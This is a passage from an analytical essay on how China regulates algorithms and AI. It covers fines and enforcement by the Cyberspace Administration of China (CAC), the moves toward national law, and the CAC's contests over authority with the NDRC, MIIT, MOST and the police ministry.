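Those penalties can be very large. On 2 July 2021, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market two days earlier. The CAC stopped DiDi from registering new users and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps. A year later it fined DiDi about 8 billion yuan for breaking the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, about 80,000 times the maximum fine in the Algorithm Provisions. The Personal Information Protection Law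 allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year.

DiDi was not punished for its algorithms, and the case says little about how the CAC would price an offence involving them.

Horsley noted in DigiChina that the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, which left the precise legal basis for the fine unclear. She thought the secrecy and the length of the review suggested that the CAC may have been motivated more by politics than by concern for data security.

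Small companies may have more to fear from losing access to customers. According to lawyers at Han Kun, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The operator told developers they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

### From ministry rules to national law

Creemers thought the draft mattered despite its low fines. He told Schoenmakers that the Chinese government often starts with ministry-level rules and light punishments to warn companies to change their practices, then later moves the rules into legislation, where "the fines and punishments can be huge". He cited data protection as a precedent and predicted that the algorithm rules would follow the same path "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through a revision of the consumer protection law.

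He was nearly right about consumer protection. In 2024 the State Council issued regulations to implement the consumer protection law. The regulations forbid businesses to charge people different prices for the same product on the same terms without their knowledge. This put a version of the CAC's rule on price discrimination one legal rank higher, though still below a law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, only partly fits the forecast. The law firm Merits & Tree describes it as laying a foundation for AI governance. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not mention the registry or give users any of the rights in the Algorithm Provisions. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for failing to stop the spread of banned content from 500,000 yuan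 to 10 million. The legislature therefore increased the penalties for online content, the CAC's oldest concern, but left most algorithm-specific duties in ministry-level rules.

A general AI law could complete the process. In 2023, Sheehan expected one and thought the CAC's rules were preparing the ground for it. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer commitment to work on AI legislation. According to Merits & Tree, the NDRC, the state's economic planner, called for faster progress on the law in July 2026. China still does not have one. The draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law would also put some algorithm duties into statute.

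Creemers gave no date, so his forecast has not failed. But more than four years after the Algorithm Provisions took effect, "not-too-distant" looks optimistic.

### Enforcement by local offices

The CAC's local offices do most of the work applying these rules, and Creemers told Kuo that they vary in competence. The Deep Synthesis Provisions put them in charge of coordinating supervision in their regions, and they are also the first to handle generative AI filings.

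Some offices handle far more filings than others. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The city's office offers companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported. An office that handles only a few models a year probably cannot offer the same service.

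Developers have complained that the process is opaque. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt after several months. Beijing's guidance scheme may be a response to this kind of problem, but it helps only companies in Beijing.

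The CAC also runs national campaigns, which local offices help carry out. Its first annual report on internet law included plans to strengthen oversight of AI-generated content, recommendation algorithms and automated decisions, according to Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025). In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 items of content. In February 2026 it acted against false content without AI labels. Merits & Tree reported in July that the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items in the first phase of another campaign that year.

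These totals may reflect stricter enforcement, more AI products, or both. The 14,000 products are more than six times the combined number of services and apps on the two official generative AI lists in October 2026. Many products therefore probably reach the public without being filed, although the CAC's figure may include very small apps and filed products that broke other rules.

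## How authority over AI is divided, and whether the CAC's lead is secure

The CAC writes most of China's binding AI rules, but it relies on other agencies to sign and help enforce them. Creemers has doubts about how well it manages those agencies. He told Kuo that the Cybersecurity Law put the CAC in charge of coordinating other ministries' cybersecurity work, and that this "has not always worked well". In data protection, the CAC and the police ministry (MPS) fought over jurisdiction for years and produced few regulations. He said the two data laws of 2021 were meant partly to clarify who was responsible for what.

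### The conflict with the police

When the legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016, the police had been running a network security scheme, the Multi-Level Protection System, for about ten years. The law added separate rules for "critical information infrastructure", the networks behind sectors such as finance, transport and energy. The CAC was meant to oversee these rules with each sector's regulator. But the police never fully handed over their cybersecurity work, as Graham Webster and Paul Triolo explain in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020). Official guidelines of September 2020 joined the two systems under police and Party leadership and hardly mentioned the CAC.

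The State Council confirmed the result in August 2021 with regulations on critical infrastructure that gave the police the national lead and the CAC a coordinating role. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) attributes this outcome to a "bureaucratic tug-of-war". The CAC kept its security reviews of technology purchases, which it had just used against DiDi.

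The CAC did better on personal data. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China*, officials tried several times after 2016 to draft detailed data protection rules, but none took effect. Both agencies wanted control of data protection because it would bring money, staff and prestige. By 2018 the leadership had moved the drafting from the ministries to the legislature, whose Personal Information Protection Law put the CAC in charge of planning and supervision. EU Cyber Direct also attributes the delay to hard trade-offs and the officials' lack of technical experience, so the feud Creemers describes is probably only part of the explanation.

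Enforcement remains divided. Wang, in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, describes a "twin peaks" model in which the CAC shares enforcement with MIIT, the industry ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also describes a large role for the police, who inspect companies and can detain suspects.

The CAC's general mandate to coordinate therefore gave it less authority than it seemed to. The CAC lost oversight of critical infrastructure to a ministry that was already doing the work. It gained oversight of personal data when a statute named it as the supervisor, but no statute has given it that role for AI.

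### MIIT and MOST in Creemers's account

Creemers says less about the industry ministry (MIIT) and the science ministry (MOST). *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance* (Creemers, 2015) explained that MIIT was nominally in charge of "online information services" before the CAC took over content. But MIIT was not mainly a censorship body, and nobody had revised the relevant regulations since 2001. After interviewing an internet policymaker in Beijing, Creemers reported that the division of tasks, departments and staff between MIIT and the CAC "remains in process". The article mentions MOST only in a list of members of Xi's leading group. Creemers named neither ministry in the Kuo interview.

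Creemers made a general prediction in 2015 that has held up well. He wrote that the leadership could centralise authority over the internet but would still need individual agencies to carry out its policies, so the old coordination problems would probably continue "albeit on reorganised lines".

The CAC's authority was still narrow in 2016. MERICS's *China Monitor 32*, published that year, describes it as above all an agency for controlling information. The German edition, *Nationale Sicherheit 2.0*, reports that MIIT and the NDRC (the state's economic planner) largely determined the economic regulation of the internet, so the NDRC's later role in AI has a precedent.

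### Who signed the AI rules

MOST led on AI before the CAC did. The State Council issued a national AI development plan in 2017, and MOST coordinated its implementation. MOST's expert committees published ethical principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, neither binding. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan write that the CAC played only a marginal role in these years.

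From 2021 the CAC was listed first on every major rule. A list in Sheehan's 2023 paper shows this for all but the last document below.

| Document | Lead agency | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding opinions on algorithms, September 2021 | CAC | Central Propaganda Department, MOST, MIIT, MPS, education and culture ministries, market and broadcasting regulators |
| Algorithm Provisions, December 2021 | CAC | MIIT, MPS, market regulator |
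| Deep Synthesis Provisions, November 2022 | CAC | MIIT, MPS |
| Draft on generative AI, April 2023 | CAC | None |
| Interim Measures, July 2023 | CAC | NDRC, MOST, MIIT, MPS, education ministry, broadcasting regulator |

According to Sheehan, the CAC writes the draft of a rule, often with help from experts at think tanks under MIIT or MOST, and brings in other agencies when the text becomes final. Their signatures commit them to the rule and give the CAC more officials to enforce it, so Sheehan does not see a long list of signatories as a sign that the CAC is weak.

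Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese officials judge an agency's influence partly by its place in the order of signatories on major regulations and by whether it coordinates their implementation, and that budgets and careers depend on these rankings. The NDRC signed none of the earlier rules in the table but was the second signatory of the Interim Measures, ahead of five other agencies.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed neither the Algorithm Provisions nor the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Sheehan attributed this to its focus on research, which has little to do with online content, and suggested in 2023 that it might return to AI regulation as regulators turned to how companies train models. MOST did sign the Interim Measures, which cover training data. But *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide Sheehan wrote after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, describes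 the ministry's part in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect. It now mostly advises the leadership on science and funds major projects.

### The NDRC as coordinator

Singer and Sheehan attribute the NDRC's rise to the state of the economy and of Chinese AI. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4 percent and Chinese companies led the world market in facial recognition, so the leadership thought the country could withstand strict controls. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese models looked far behind. American export controls threatened the supply of chips, growth in 2022 was only 3.1 percent, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The leadership wanted growth, which is the NDRC's responsibility. They describe the NDRC as "challenging the CAC's dominance".

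The NDRC gained several powers in this period. It promoted a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. Its National Data Bureau took over some of the CAC's authority over data. It also leads the "AI+" plan, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

Sheehan reports that the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries but never announced this. The task is the NDRC's most important new one and the hardest to verify. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group on AI policy, but he cannot confirm it, and he does not know how well the coordination works. He warns that outsiders find China's turf wars very hard to understand and that parts of his guide are informed speculation. The NDRC's signature on the Interim Measures, second in the list, is firmer evidence,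 but it proves only that the NDRC took a prominent part in one rule.

Sheehan's advice to American officials shows how he thinks the two agencies divide the work. He recommends the CAC for talks about mandatory testing of AI models and the NDRC for talks about AI policy as a whole. He also considers the NDRC a logical leader for the Chinese delegation. He writes that the CAC focuses on ideology and domestic affairs and has little experience discussing regulation with foreign officials. Creemers told Kuo that the CAC once wanted a larger role in global digital governance, but has mainly supported the foreign ministry since the downfall of its first director, Lu Wei.

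### Labelling, ethics review and human-like AI

The CAC led the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content, which require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The CAC is familiar with this kind of regulation, since the labels show users and platforms where content came from.

MIIT led the 2025 regulation on AI ethics reviews. MOST had started the push for mandatory reviews in sensitive fields and had written a draft on science ethics in 2021, so this was a loss for MOST rather than for the CAC. Tom Abram's July 2026 remark that MOST handles AI ethics therefore seems out of date for binding rules.

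The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like AI services best shows the agency's ambitions, because it covers emotional dependence on chatbots, which MIIT or a health agency might also have had a claim to regulate.

MIIT also does much of the technical work behind the CAC's own rules. Its research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has worked closely with the CAC on AI governance, and bodies under the ministry write industry standards and test and certify products. The CAC needed such help at first. When its officials met AI companies to discuss their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives had to explain it with metaphors. MIIT could use its expertise to compete with the CAC, but so far it has mostly used it to support CAC-led rules.

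### Rank in the party-state

In one sentence of a short book review, Zhang doubts that the CAC has overtaken the Central Propaganda Department or the NDRC. Zhang gives no evidence, though supporting evidence is easy to find.

In 2015 Creemers described the awkward position of Lu Wei, who reported to the head of the Propaganda Department as one of its deputies and directly to Xi as director of the CAC. Some observers thought the new internet bureaucracy was already outstripping the old propaganda apparatus, but Creemers called the relationship unclear. The CAC's line to Xi may since have become less direct. Sheehan reports that the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is now chaired by Xi's very powerful chief of staff, Cai Qi, rather than by Xi himself.

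Sheehan calls the NDRC a "super ministry" with great power over funding and links to three of the country's most senior leaders. The CAC's party status probably gives it more clout than most ministries, as Creemers argues, but the NDRC looks like an exception. The CAC has some economic power, since it oversees a fund that takes "golden shares" (small stakes with special rights) in major internet companies, but this is much less than the NDRC's influence over national investment.

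The best reply to Zhang is that an agency can lead on AI rules without outranking every other body. The CAC signed ahead of the Propaganda Department in 2021 and ahead of the NDRC in 2023 because it had drafted the documents. Even if Zhang is entirely right about rank, the CAC could keep doing this drafting.

MOST's experience also suggests that party status matters less than Creemers implies. In 2023 the Party placed the office of a new Central Science and Technology Commission in MOST, much as the CAC is the office of the cyberspace commission. This gave MOST a party role at the top of the system, yet its part in domestic AI regulation shrank. The CAC's existing powers over content and data seem to explain its lead better than its party status does.

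### The limits of the CAC's legal powers

In her 2022 article for DigiChina, Horsley argued that the CAC's power to make rules on its own was unclear outside two fields, online content and the transfer of data abroad. The CAC's behaviour suggested that it saw the problem. In October 2021 it relied on three statutes to issue draft rules on data exports. A month later it published a much broader draft regulation on network data, this time citing a specific assignment from the State Council and saying it had worked with other departments.

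The CAC was bolder with DiDi, reviewing the company's share sale in New York. Horsley could find no clear legal authority for this review, because the rules then in force dealt with purchases of products and services that might endanger security. Eight days after opening it, the CAC proposed rules that would require companies holding the personal data of more than a million people to undergo a review before listing abroad. It issued this draft alone, although Horsley reads the Cybersecurity Law as requiring it to act jointly with other regulators.

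Joint rulemaking is the obvious answer for AI, because a rule signed by MIIT, the police and the market regulator can draw on their powers as well as the CAC's. For example, the Algorithm Provisions include clauses on unfair pricing, which the market regulator's powers cover better than any power over content could.

Data law also gives the CAC a firmer basis for regulating AI than Horsley's two fields suggest. As EU Cyber Direct explains, the Personal Information Protection Law began as a measure against theft and fraud, but its final version also targets business models that use algorithms to recommend content or schedule workers. Because the CAC supervises this law, it can defend many of its algorithm rules as data protection.

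The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law seems to have settled whether the CAC may issue departmental rules, but not on which subjects. Preventing emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, is only loosely connected to content or personal data. Still, the CAC seems unlikely to be stopped in court, since Horsley found no lawsuit against the central agency. Another ministry with a competing claim is a more realistic check, as the police showed with critical infrastructure.

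### Beyond online content

Sheehan wrote in 2023 that the CAC's lead "may grow more tenuous" as regulators moved beyond online content to self-driving cars, financial technology and research on the most advanced models. The CAC existed to control content, so there was no obvious reason for it to lead on any of these.

Two years later, Singer and Sheehan listed a key agency for each period of Chinese AI policy: MOST from 2017, the CAC from 2020, and the CAC with the NDRC from late 2022. For the period that began in early 2025, they wrote "TBD". Chinese AI had recovered, which in the past had led to more control, but the economy was still weak, which had led to less. They pointed to the labelling measures and a CAC-led plan for digital identity cards as signs of tighter control, but did not predict which agency would lead.

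By 2026 Sheehan was much clearer, and his guide calls the CAC "The Regulator" and the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. It also reports that over about two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have widened their focus to include psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the practical risks of AI agents. In 2025 two of those bodies published a framework of AI risks that includes humans losing control of AI. The standards committee TC260 is turning the framework into technical standards and has set up an AI safety working group that Sheehan expects to become central to how China handles the risks of frontier models.

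The CAC has kept its lead on binding rules while moving beyond content, roughly the opposite of what Sheehan feared. Its setback came on generative AI, which was close to its core competence. The NDRC gained influence there because the leadership was worried about growth, and the move beyond content had little to do with it.

Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason why content control may matter less with chatbots. A forbidden social media post can reach millions, whereas a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user at a time. If officials accept this argument, the CAC has more reason to look for other risks to regulate, which may partly explain its recent interest in psychological harm and agents.

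The 2023 objection is stronger for AI in industry, where MIIT leads. Authority over the safety of frontier models is also contested. In 2024 parts of the bureaucracy competed to host a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The government settled on an association of existing organisations. People in the field told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC. But the CAC has the standards and the testing system, and it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

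In the most recent change, the CAC opened a single filing system in November 2026, which strengthens its position as the agency companies have to deal with.

A general AI law could still redistribute these powers, but it would not necessarily weaken the CAC. The 2021 data laws increased the CAC's authority over personal data.
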